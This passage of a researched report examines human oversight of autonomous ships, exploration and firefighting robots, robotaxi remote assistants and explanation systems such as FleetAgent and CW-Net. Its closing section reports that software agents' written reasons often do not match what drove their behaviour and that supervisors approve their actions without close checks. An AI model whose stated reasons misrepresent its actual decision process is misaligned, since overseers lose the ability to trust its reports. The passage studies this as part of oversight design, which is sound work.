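The code leaves the number of ships per operator to the approval process, and adding a second ship to a control centre may require a review of the original approval. According to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session*, Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee postponed the matter to a trial period after the code's adoption. Training guidance will also come during that period, and mandatory training standards will come later. The committee planned to design the trial period in December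 2026, and the target date for a mandatory code is 2030.

### The *Marit*: two people on board

Crewless cargo transport is still at an early stage. The electric ship *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord in Norway without a crew. In July 2026, it was still awaiting final approval and had two people on board who could take control if necessary (Krogness, 2026, *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*). The code would place the master of a ship staffed this way on board, so removing the last two people would also move the final responsibility ashore.

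Remote supervision is further along on smaller uncrewed vessels. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, reports in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that the company can run several surveillance vessels in the Middle East at once from a control centre ashore, where operators intervene when required.

Krogness also describes SEAMLESS, a European research project developing a way for one shore crew to supervise several cargo ships. In normal operation, the crew's screens show only the most critical information. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew receives an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility for some of them.

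This addresses simultaneous alerts, which overwhelmed viewers of the DroneResponse missions. But the second crew needs time to understand a ship it has not been watching, and the switch to a full view depends on the ship detecting that it is in difficulty. The freighter that was using the wrong speed for a crossing vessel would have predicted a safe pass and raised no alert.

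## Ground robots: when to call the supervisor

A shore crew that sees a ship's full details only when the ship reports trouble depends on it to call at the right moment. The supervisor of a robot exploring a tunnel or a burning building depends on the robot in the same way, and may have other work to do. If the robot calls at every pause, the supervisor keeps dropping that work or stops answering. But if it waits until it is certainly stuck, it may have stood still for minutes before it calls.

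Australian researchers trained a robot to decide when to call its supervisor. In a field trial, it explored more ground with fewer alerts, but the researchers did not test whether giving a reason for the alerts would have helped. Dutch researchers tested explanations of who should make a decision and found that people took more decisions back from a robot when they saw the possible consequences.

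### What an alert costs

Imagine that a robot pauses 100 times in a shift. It is stuck in 20 cases, and in the other 80 it is replanning and will soon move on. An alert takes half a minute of the supervisor's time, and a failure without an alert leaves the robot idle for five minutes. The robot could use a sensitive alert rule or a strict one:

| | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for real failures (of 20) | 19 | 14 |
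| False alarms (of 80 harmless pauses) | 40 | 8 |
| Total cost if an alert takes half a minute | 34.5 min | 41 min |
| Total cost if an alert takes one minute | 64 min | 52 min |

The sensitive rule is better when alerts take little time to handle, even though most of them are false. If the supervisor is busy and each interruption takes a full minute, the strict rule is better. In the example, a minute of the robot's time counts the same as a minute of the supervisor's. If a missed failure could destroy the robot, many more false alarms would be worthwhile, at least until the supervisor began to ignore them.

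The example also assumes that the supervisor can always free the robot. More generally, an alert is worth sending if

chance of being stuck × chance that help works × time lost without help > cost of the alert.

If an alert takes half a minute and being stuck loses five minutes, the robot should call only when the chance that it is stuck, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor succeeds, exceeds 10%. A robot that is 40% likely to be stuck should call a supervisor who succeeds half the time (20%), but not one who succeeds one time in five (8%).

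### When people step in without alerts

Supervisors who decide for themselves when to step in also differ in how long they wait. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, participants could step in once by giving the robot a new point to head for. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five experienced operators. Novices reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while the others gave it more time to free itself.

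Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour, so the robot's actions can't explain the difference. But the simulation ended as soon as a participant stepped in, so novices who acted too soon never saw the robot recover and could not learn to wait.

### How the robot learns when to call

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), from Monash University and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, used data from this experiment to train an alert policy. They tested it on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and compared it with a system that used fixed thresholds. That system sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10 seconds. Such a rule treats a robot replanning at a junction the same way as one wedged behind a rock, if both stand still for long enough.

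The learned policy monitors more inputs: the robot's speed and change of position, the area explored, the time since the last alert and a local map of obstacles. It uses a sequence of recent readings, so it can respond when progress gradually slows. At each step, it either lets the robot continue or calls the supervisor.

The researchers trained it by offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded missions which choices lead to the most reward. They used 134 simulated missions, with simulated helpers modelled on the people in the earlier experiment. The rewards worked as follows:

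- The policy gained one point at each step when the explored area grew and lost one when it didn't.
- An alert earned between 6 and 11 points if the helper stepped in and the robot then explored more. It lost one point if the help achieved nothing.
- If nobody answered an alert, it lost one point if the robot made progress anyway and gained one if the robot stayed stuck.

The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after help. These predictions serve much the same purpose as the two chances in the formula above. In the field trial, alerts were most common when the robot was likely to make little progress alone and help was likely to work.

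These rewards make sense for exploration but could weaken oversight. They discourage the policy from calling when help is likely to fail, so a supervisor who is bad at freeing robots might hear less about stuck ones. Someone responsible for the robot needs to know it is stuck even if they can't free it.

### Three sessions with Spot

Twenty people, most of them novices, each supervised Spot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts, one had threshold alerts and one had learned alerts, and the order was random. Throughout, participants also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected. As supervisors on the loop, they could answer an alert by placing a new point on the map, or decide that the robot didn't need help.

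| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | n/a | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, Spot explored 19% more ground than with no alerts and 14% more than with threshold alerts. Workload was also significantly lower than in the other two sessions. The difference in recovery time could be due to chance.

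Jiang and colleagues do not report how often participants intervened, but their averages roughly suggest that about eight alerts per session led to a useful intervention under the threshold policy and about seven under the learned one. Other alerts fell from about nine per session to four. The learned policy therefore seems to have saved attention mainly by sending fewer alerts that did not lead to a useful intervention, including those that participants chose to ignore.

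There is less evidence about missed failures because the logs were not detailed enough to compare how the systems handled different kinds of failure. The larger explored area is only an indirect sign that the policy caught the failures that mattered. Some of the progress after an intervention might have happened without it. To check this, the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

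Even the learned policy called the supervisor about once every 56 seconds. Five such robots would produce an alert about every 11 seconds, roughly as long as the average recovery took. The supervisor would then have to rank the robots by urgency, as with a fleet of driverless road vehicles.

### An alert without a reason

The threshold alerts came with a generic request to intervene, and the paper describes no explanation with the learned ones. The trial therefore tests the timing of alerts, not the value of explaining them. An explanation might matter more for the learned alerts, because they may arrive before the supervisor can see anything wrong. By the time a threshold alert arrives, the robot has visibly stopped or is going back over ground it has already covered.

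The part of the network that estimates future reward decides whether to call the supervisor, and it is separate from the network's two predictions. Those predictions could easily be worded as an explanation, such as "Little progress expected without help, and a new route will probably work," but the explanation would often fit the decision without being the reason for it.

In simulation, the researchers also tested a simpler rule that would let the robot give its true reason for calling. The robot called whenever its predicted progress was below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help was above 0.2, on scales from 0 to 1. With this rule, it explored 5% to 6% less than with the full policy. It also sent more alerts. When the simulated helpers were experts, it sent about 15 per mission, compared with 11 under the full policy. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for alerts that include the true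 reason, although the supervisor still wouldn't know why the network predicted so little progress.

### Firefighting robots that hand over decisions

Rotterdam's fire brigade already steers robots by remote control into buildings too dangerous for firefighters. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) proposes a more autonomous robot that estimates how morally sensitive each decision is, meaning how much it affects people's welfare, rights or values. The robot makes the less sensitive decisions itself and passes the rest to a person, who can also take over any decision the robot has kept. The person is in the loop for the decisions passed to them and on the loop for the others.

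The threshold here determines whether the robot or the supervisor decides, whereas the confidence threshold in DroneResponse determined how much explanation to show. The most serious failure occurs when the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision and the supervisor lets it.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested the idea with 72 people, mostly young university graduates, in a simulated building with 14 offices. The researchers asked firefighters what affects such decisions, had 54 people rate example situations, and derived formulas that score sensitivity from 0 to 6. For sending firefighters to a victim far from the source of the fire, in a building above the safe temperature, the formula is

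sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building collapses.

With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47. Each participant worked with two robots. The less autonomous one handed over decisions scoring above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous one handed over only those scoring above 5.0, so it would keep this decision until fewer than 30 minutes were left. The researchers set these limits on either side of 4.2, the score at which the raters would become uncomfortable with a robot deciding.

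Both robots always stated the situation, the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide. One group of participants received nothing more. A second also saw Shapley values showing how much each factor had contributed to the score. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

Participants who saw the consequences overrode the robots more often than the other two groups did, mainly by making decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did so more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups showed no such increase. However, explanations were only weakly linked to behaviour overall, and they had no significant effect on trust or on the researchers' combined measure of human control.

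The factor contributions, unlike the list of consequences, explained how the robot had calculated the score, but they made no clear difference to how often people overrode the robot. A supervisor deciding whether to step in may find it more useful to know what could happen next than how the robot chose who should decide.

More overrides do not necessarily mean better decisions. Most participants rescued every victim, whichever explanation they saw. The 4.2 limit is also an average of people's comfort, so it doesn't determine who should have decided in a particular case. Measured against that limit, though, supervision was poor. Participants took back only 27% of the decisions scoring from 4.2 to 5.0 that the more autonomous robot kept. Only 53% noticed a difference between the robots, although one handed over 71% of its decisions and the other 19%.

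Supervisors may also have no time for explanations. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* found that experts made little use of them during a simulated task but afterwards called them useful, and suggests time pressure or too much trust in the agent as the reason. Letting people open explanations on request may make little difference. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024), a Delft bachelor's thesis with 40 participants, found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction between explanations on request and explanations that were always visible.

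### A robot that asks at every step

In the doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) tested a small wheeled robot that keeps the operator in the loop for every leg of its journey. The robot proposes three destinations, shows how far each is from victims, doors and obstacles and how cluttered the route is, and waits for the operator to pick one before driving there.

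Four people tried both this system and ordinary joystick control, with the camera blurred to imitate smoke. They typically crashed three times with the joystick and less than once with the proposals. But they explored 87.5% of the rooms with the joystick and only 37.5% with the proposals. Two of the four said they hardly used the chart that explained the robot's choices. With so few people, these figures are only a rough guide, but they illustrate how stopping for approval at every step can reduce exploration.

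Another 26 people, who watched videos of both systems, rated the joystick as less work and easier to use, whereas most of those who had driven the robot found the joystick more frustrating. This is a reason for caution about the MIRIAM explanation ratings and the DroneResponse results, since participants in those studies also watched recordings.

### Hazards on the ground and in the air

The cross-platform study by Wang and colleagues kept the timing of the alert fixed and varied the information given with it. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, a sound warned of danger, and up to three other vehicles converged from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second. That would leave just over three seconds to react, but participants only had to report what was approaching and had no time limit.

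They did this with camera views alone, with a vibrating vest that indicated each hazard's direction, and with both. Each person completed three trials in each of the six conditions.

| Average self-rating | Cameras | Vest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, ground | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Situation awareness, air | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground (out of 10) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
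| Workload, air (out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Supervisors had significantly lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. The vest raised awareness with or without the cameras. Unlike the warning sound, it indicated where the danger was, though it did not explain why the vehicles were approaching. A stuck robot's alert could similarly mark the obstacle on the map.

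The awareness score makes the drone result harder to interpret. It adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation is. With cameras alone, the extra demand of watching the drone lowered the score by about 5.6 points, slightly more than the whole 5.3-point gap between car and drone, so participants may have been reporting mostly that the drone was harder to watch. The researchers also asked them for the number, positions and order of the hazards, but did not include the accuracy of these answers among their measures.

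In the study, hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from only eight positions on one level around the car. A drone crossing an empty field could still be easier to monitor than a car at a busy junction, so the results don't show that aircraft are always harder to supervise, or how many drones or cars one person could supervise.

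## Driverless road vehicles: remote assistants and German law

Driverless taxis and lorries also request help when they can't decide what to do, and a taxi that waits too long for an answer blocks a public road. The people who answer, usually called remote assistants, may work thousands of kilometres away. They look at video from the vehicle's cameras, answer a question or approve a route, and move on to another vehicle, often within seconds. They have far less time to understand the situation than someone supervising a ship in open water.

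German law requires a driverless vehicle to tell its supervisor when it has had to stop, and to supply the information needed to decide what happens next. The law is less clear about whether the vehicle must give its reasons. Two recent research systems, FleetAgent and CW-Net, explain what a self-driving vehicle is doing, but their developers did not test either on remote assistants.

### Who performs the driving task

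*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies remote work by what the vehicle does with a person's input. Driving software senses its surroundings, plans a path, and acts by controlling the steering, throttle and brakes. If the input feeds into sensing or planning, the person is giving remote assistance and the vehicle still performs the driving task. If the input goes straight to the controls, the person is driving remotely. Remote monitoring means watching the data the vehicle sends. The paper treats it as part of the other two jobs, because people can monitor effectively only if they know what they are looking for.

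The equipment on the desk doesn't determine whether a remote operator is driving a vehicle or assisting it. Suppose a vehicle stops because it can't classify a dark patch on the road as an obstacle or a shadow. The operator could respond by using a steering wheel to "drive" straight over the patch on the screen. If the vehicle uses this only as evidence that the patch is harmless, and then plans its own path, the operator has assisted it.

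In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also ruled out remote driving. Tesla lets its operators, as a last resort, take control of a vehicle that has stopped or almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. In China, Baidu launched its robotaxis with remote operators who could take control if necessary, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025).

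Waymo has a tool that is close to the border between remote assistance and remote driving. A specially trained assistant can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo had used the tool only in training. By Shi and colleagues' test, this would be remote driving if the command went straight to the car's controls, and assistance if the car planned the movement itself.

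The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks the word "assistance" understates what remote assistants do. They may have to judge whether a traffic light is red or whether a robotaxi may pass a stopped school bus, and in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* Koopman counts such judgements as parts of the driving task. Waymo told a Senate committee that its vehicle is always in charge of that task. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it.

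Shi and colleagues use a definition of the driving task that supports this objection, since it includes recognising and classifying objects as well as steering. Their test still helps engineers identify who needs a fast connection and continuous video, but it does not show who made the judgement that safety depended on. If an assistant wrongly reports that a school bus has no lights flashing, the vehicle may steer perfectly but still drive past the bus.

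### A robotaxi at roadworks

Suppose a road crew has coned off a robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi can only get past by crossing the centre line, and a worker is waving traffic through. The steps below follow Motional's description of its remote assistance.

The vehicle detects that it needs help, stops safely and sends a request with some context and a proposed plan. An assistant looks through the vehicle's outside cameras, then approves the plan or suggests another path. The vehicle checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger. If the assistant can't solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

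By the do-nothing test, the assistant's position changes along the way:

| Moment | If the assistant does nothing | Position of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving towards the roadworks | The vehicle keeps driving | On the loop if watching and able to intervene, otherwise out of it |
| Stopped at the cones | The vehicle waits | In the loop |
| Passing the cones after approval | The vehicle completes the manoeuvre | On the loop if still watching and able to stop it |
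| Back in its own lane | The vehicle keeps driving | As at the start |

Waymo's assistants do not watch vehicles between requests, so they are out of the loop for most of a journey. A Waymo car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed without it, and it keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits. The company reports that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers, and in those cases the assistant is not in the loop either.

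The companies' main safeguard is that the vehicle can reject bad advice. In one Waymo video, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. This safeguard works well when the vehicle can detect the danger and the advice concerns only where to go.

It works less well when the advice changes what the vehicle treats as a danger. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who marks an area as drivable although the vehicle has detected an object there. The vehicle may then ignore the object, making it less able to avoid a collision. They conclude that the assistant must keep watching whenever advice takes a vehicle outside the conditions its software can handle. At the roadworks, if an assistant had dismissed a low barrier as a shadow, the vehicle would have lost its own basis for rejecting the advice.

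Koopman (2026) gives school buses as a counterexample to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice. When a vehicle requests help determining whether a bus is loading children, its computer is uncertain of the answer, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

A reason for the request could help the assistant avoid such mistakes. In the same situation, a vehicle could send "Lane blocked, approve path?" or "Cannot tell whether the worker is signalling stop or go". The first request directs the assistant's attention to the cones and the gap beside them, and the second to the worker's hands. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists ambiguous hand gestures and temporary construction zones among the things an assistant may have to interpret.

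Motional's assistants receive "situational context", which may include such a reason. Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can see its planned actions. This covers the vehicle's state and plan (level 1 of the SAT model), but not necessarily its reasoning (level 2). Even with a reason, an assistant might approve a bad plan, as people often did in the control-station experiments. Waymo and Motional measure how quickly their assistants deal with requests, which could add to the pressure to approve whatever the vehicle proposes. Waymo also measures whether the answers are correct.

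### The German technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. The amendment created the role of technical supervisor, which a human must fill, and an ordinance added details in 2022. Shi and colleagues classify the supervisor as a remote assistant, because the vehicle must always be able to perform the driving task itself.

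In their account of the law, the vehicle must put itself into a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop, in any of these situations:

- continuing would break a traffic rule
- it has reached the limits of its system or its approved area
- it has a technical fault

The vehicle must then clearly notify the technical supervisor and provide the necessary information. The supervisor assesses the situation and decides whether to approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed, or suggests a different one. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and can refuse it if it might endanger someone.

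In the German version of the roadworks example, the robotaxi stops because crossing a solid centre line would break a traffic rule. It proposes to cross anyway and waits for approval, so the supervisor is in the loop. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle, which would put them on the loop while it is driving. But the law does not generally require them to watch it continuously, so they may learn about a problem only when the vehicle alerts them.

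The supervisor can stop the vehicle but can't force it to carry out a manoeuvre that its system has classified as dangerous. Under the international code for autonomous ships, by contrast, remote operators should be able to override the system. The difference is sensible because stopping is often enough to make a car safe but usually isn't enough for a ship.

Whether the required information amounts to an explanation depends on what counts as "necessary". The supervisor also evaluates signals about whether the vehicle's equipment is working, which helps to distinguish a fault from a blocked road. A notice such as "stopped because the only route crosses a solid line" would be a causal explanation, and the vehicle could easily produce it because it has applied a written rule. If a neural network stopped the vehicle because the scene looked unfamiliar, there might be no equally short and truthful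 explanation. A camera picture, the equipment signals and a proposed path could still be enough for the supervisor to decide.

There is a good argument that the supervisor needs to know why the vehicle stopped. A picture of a vehicle stopped in front of cones looks the same whether it stopped for the cones or for an object that isn't there. If it stopped for an object that isn't there, it could stop again a few metres after the supervisor releases the proposed path. However, finding the reason is partly the supervisor's job, because the ordinance requires the supervisor to investigate and document what triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and whether it was necessary, before the vehicle leaves that state. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the law therefore requires evidence for a decision and an account of what caused the stop, but it does not clearly require the vehicle to explain its own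 reasoning.

Separate rules have allowed remote driving on German public roads since December 2025, for a five-year trial period. Under these rules, a person drives the vehicle remotely and must watch the road throughout. The driver hardly needs an explanation of the steering but depends on an up-to-date picture.

Delay therefore matters much more. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds between its cars and its assistants abroad. If someone drove remotely over that link, the picture would take a quarter of a second to arrive and the command another quarter to return. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel

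13.9 m/s × 0.5 s ≈ 7 metres

before it responded, in addition to the distance it covered while the driver reacted. An assistant advising a stationary car over the same link would barely notice the delay.

### Staffing, requests and surges

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is one for every 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet is always parked or charging. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo refused to publish its official ratio.

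The usual estimate of how many agents one person can supervise assumes that the person keeps returning to the same agents. Waymo instead pools its assistants and sends each request to one who is free and trained for that type of question. This uses their time efficiently, but an assistant may know nothing about a vehicle until its request appears.

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles request help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential, and Aurora said only that it varies. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. That suggests its vehicles got much better at passing obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, we can't tell whether they request help less often.

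The published figures allow a rough estimate of Waymo's workload. Waymo provides 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each of the 70 assistants on duty. If every trip led to one request that took 30 seconds (an invented figure), each assistant would be busy for 17 minutes of the hour, so 70 could plausibly be enough on an ordinary day.

A surge is different. If 1,000 vehicles asked for help at once, clearing the queue would take

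1,000 × 30 / 70 ≈ 430 seconds,

so the last vehicle would wait about seven minutes. It would wait longer if only some of the assistants were trained for that question. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars asked assistants to confirm what to do at many of the dark junctions. The company later acknowledged that a backlog had delayed answers and added to congestion.

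Better explanations would shorten the time needed to answer each request, but reducing unnecessary requests would help more. A confirmation that causes almost no delay on a quiet day can hold up every vehicle queued behind it in an emergency, when many vehicles send requests at once. A single message that the lights are out across a district, with one answer for all the vehicles there, would prevent much of the queue. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis. Offering fewer robotaxis prevents new trips but does not help vehicles that are already stuck.

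Companies also differ in how they manage fatigue. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. May Mobility's assistants work just under seven hours, excluding breaks, and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

Little public information is available about remote assistants' mistakes. Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional was the only company to answer directly, and it reported none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the details as confidential, and Zoox pointed to its public crash reports. Aurora repeated that its staff only advise, while Nuro and Tesla neither described such events nor ruled them out. Waymo takes assistants off live work as soon as they make a mistake and retrains them, but it can do this only for mistakes it discovers, and a wrong answer that causes no harm may look like a quick, successful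 one.

### FleetAgent: choosing which vehicle to look at

A vehicle that is making a mistake may not ask for help. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that checks the plans of a whole fleet and shows staff which vehicles to look at first. This would put staff back on the loop for vehicles they are not watching.

Each vehicle sends a message with nearby lane lines and crossings, the positions and predicted paths of other road users, and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a set of camera images. The smaller size cut the transmission delay over a public 5G network from 800–1,000 milliseconds to 80–200.

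On a server, one component selects the items most relevant to the planned path, and a language model describes the scene, explains and evaluates the plan, and gives an urgency score from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan should score 0, a safe but inefficient one 5, and an immediate danger 10. In one example, a vehicle slows down for oncoming traffic. FleetAgent correctly classifies the plan as safe and gives it a low score, while some general-purpose models misclassify it as a dangerous stop.

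The researchers built their data from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. To create bad plans, they replaced the human driver's action with a different kind, such as accelerating instead of keeping a steady speed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. The resulting dataset has 12,754 examples for training and 1,982 for testing.

An urgency score failed if it was lower than the human-approved score or more than two points higher. A separate program checked whether the text was acceptable.

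| Model and input | Urgency scores that failed | Text judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent, compact messages | 12.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, text version of the messages | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text version | 15.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, camera images | 15.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text version | 16.0% | 78.6% |

Peng and colleagues report that FleetAgent reduced failures by 19.9% relative to Qwen with text. The failure rate fell by three percentage points, or about 60 of the 1,982 cases. Against GPT-4o, the difference is about 30 cases. Gemini had an advantage on the text measure because it had drafted the reference answers. All of these general-purpose models were well behind the best ones of 2026. It is more worrying for a supervisor that 44% of FleetAgent's explanations fell short of the standard.

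The failure rate is also a poor measure of whether FleetAgent catches dangerous plans. Of the test cases, 1,693 used the human driver's real movement and only 289 used a substitute. If every human plan deserved a 0 and every substitute at least a 5, a program that gave every plan a 2 would fail only on the substitutes, which are 14.6% of cases. It would have a lower failure rate than Qwen while missing every bad plan. The real scores are probably less clear-cut, since some substitutes may be harmless. Still, a useful evaluation would report missed dangers separately from false alarms.

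FleetAgent's response time is another limit. It averaged 4.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 61 metres. A collision might happen before a person could read that a plan was immediately dangerous. The system seems better suited to less urgent problems, such as a car that keeps choosing an inefficient route round a closure.

Like the surrogate models of survey vessels, FleetAgent has no information about how the vehicle's software chose the path, so the reasons it gives may be false. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, the message won't include the pedestrian. FleetAgent would then approve a plan that the camera picture would have shown to be wrong.

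The researchers had no access to a working remote-operations system. They evaluated FleetAgent on recorded data and left tests with human operators for later, so it is unknown whether the messages help anyone choose the right vehicle or understand it faster.

### CW-Net: reasons from inside the planner

The robotaxi company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took a different approach to faithfulness by building the explanation into the software that chooses the car's path. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, CW-Net.

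The original planner was a neural network that scored possible paths by how closely they resembled human driving, and chose the highest-scoring path. CW-Net replaces its final scoring layer with two new ones. The first estimates how well the situation fits concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second scores each path using only those estimates. A dashboard shows the same estimates as percentages, so the displayed concepts always contribute to the planner's choice. In simulation, adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%.

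An explanation can be faithful to the planner even when the planner has misread the road. In tests on a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But CW-Net's reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place; the explanation had correctly identified the planner's mistake.

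Elsewhere, the car stopped before a pick-up area. The driver thought the area had caused the stop, but CW-Net indicated that parked vehicles were too close. When the driver moved the car away from them, CW-Net's reading fell and the car set off.

In the third case, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started later tests at lower speeds. The researchers then found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate, rule-based safety system had stopped the car. CW-Net was faithful to the planner, but it could not explain the stop, because the planner had not caused it. An explanation of the whole car would also have to report when the safety system had taken over.

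On test data, CW-Net found 77% of the scenes that fitted a concept, but only 23% of the concept labels it gave were correct. It also can't explain why the planner treats a scene as containing a stopped vehicle. The version published in *Nature* in September 2026 learned from 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

In an online study, 120 people saw reconstructions of the three cases. Those who received CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first belief (an average rating of 3.37) than those who received a generic explanation (5.46). The difference is large, but CW-Net's explanations pointed to another cause, so people could do well just by believing them. The study did not include cases in which CW-Net was misleading. MIT News reports that later online studies, using situations from Las Vegas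 roads, found that the explanations also helped people predict what a car would do.

CW-Net's explanations are meant for safety drivers, for engineers who test and improve the software and, in future, for passengers. The safety driver could look out of the car window and had time over repeated tests to form and check a theory about the car's behaviour. A remote assistant may have only a few seconds and a single request to go on. An assistant who saw "approaching stopped vehicle" beside a picture of an empty lane could still know exactly what to correct, though the researchers have not tested this. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, explains that the tests used an older, experimental planner with known gaps. Those gaps gave CW-Net something to explain, but they may also have made its explanations more useful than they would be with a better planner.

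### How to regulate remote help

The law professor Matthew Wansley argues that remote help is critical to safety whether staff drive the vehicle or only advise. Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026) lists the main risks as a failing connection, a surge in requests, and staff who are tired or misunderstand the situation. Wansley wants regulators to find unreasonable risks before they cause harm, but to let companies choose how to manage them. To do this, Wansley proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

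An adversarial audit could include requests with misleading proposals, to measure how often assistants approve them and how often the vehicle then refuses. This would test the claim the companies rely on most. An emergency simulation could repeat the San Francisco power cut and measure how long vehicles wait. Geofencing, which restricts where vehicles may go, could keep them out of a district where a fire or power cut would otherwise leave dozens of them requesting help.

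The companies maintain that their vehicles are safe even without an answer from a remote assistant. The vehicles are designed to stop or pull over if the connection fails or nobody responds. Waymo also points to its first 127 million driverless miles, over which its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This record includes the effects of any mistakes by its assistants, so it is good evidence that such mistakes have not made the service dangerous overall. It is weaker evidence about rare emergencies, when a car that stops safely can still block a fire engine.

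Waymo has already undergone a voluntary outside audit. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its centres and confirmed that its remote assistance followed an industry guide to best practice. Such an audit checks that a company follows its procedures, which is a less demanding test than trying to make those procedures fail.

Confidentiality is a harder conflict to resolve. Waymo argues that publishing its request rates and staffing ratios would help competitors. Regulators could meet that objection by inspecting the figures privately, but they would also need to decide who is responsible when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. Some US state laws define the driving system itself as the driver. An interview in Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* suggests that this leaves remote assistants' legal status unclear when their information changes what the vehicle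 does. To resolve such a case, investigators would need a record of the vehicle's request, what the assistant could see and any explanation from the vehicle.

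## Software agents: supervising long tasks through their own reports

After a robotaxi accident, investigators would need a record of the vehicle's requests and what its assistant could see. Software agents can leave a much fuller record, but their supervisors often read little of it. A language model chooses each step of the agent's task, such as opening a file or running a command, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. The agent may work for hours on a rented computer in another country, and its supervisor knows what it is doing only from text on a screen. The agent can delete a database, publish private data or pay the wrong person.

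The supervisor of an underwater vehicle gets too little information because the link is slow, whereas a software agent can send a record of everything it does and its supervisor doesn't have time to read it all. Most of the evidence on how supervisors handle this comes from coding agents. Supervisors of these agents often approve actions without looking closely, and the agents' written reasons don't always match what drove their behaviour.

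### How long the tasks have become

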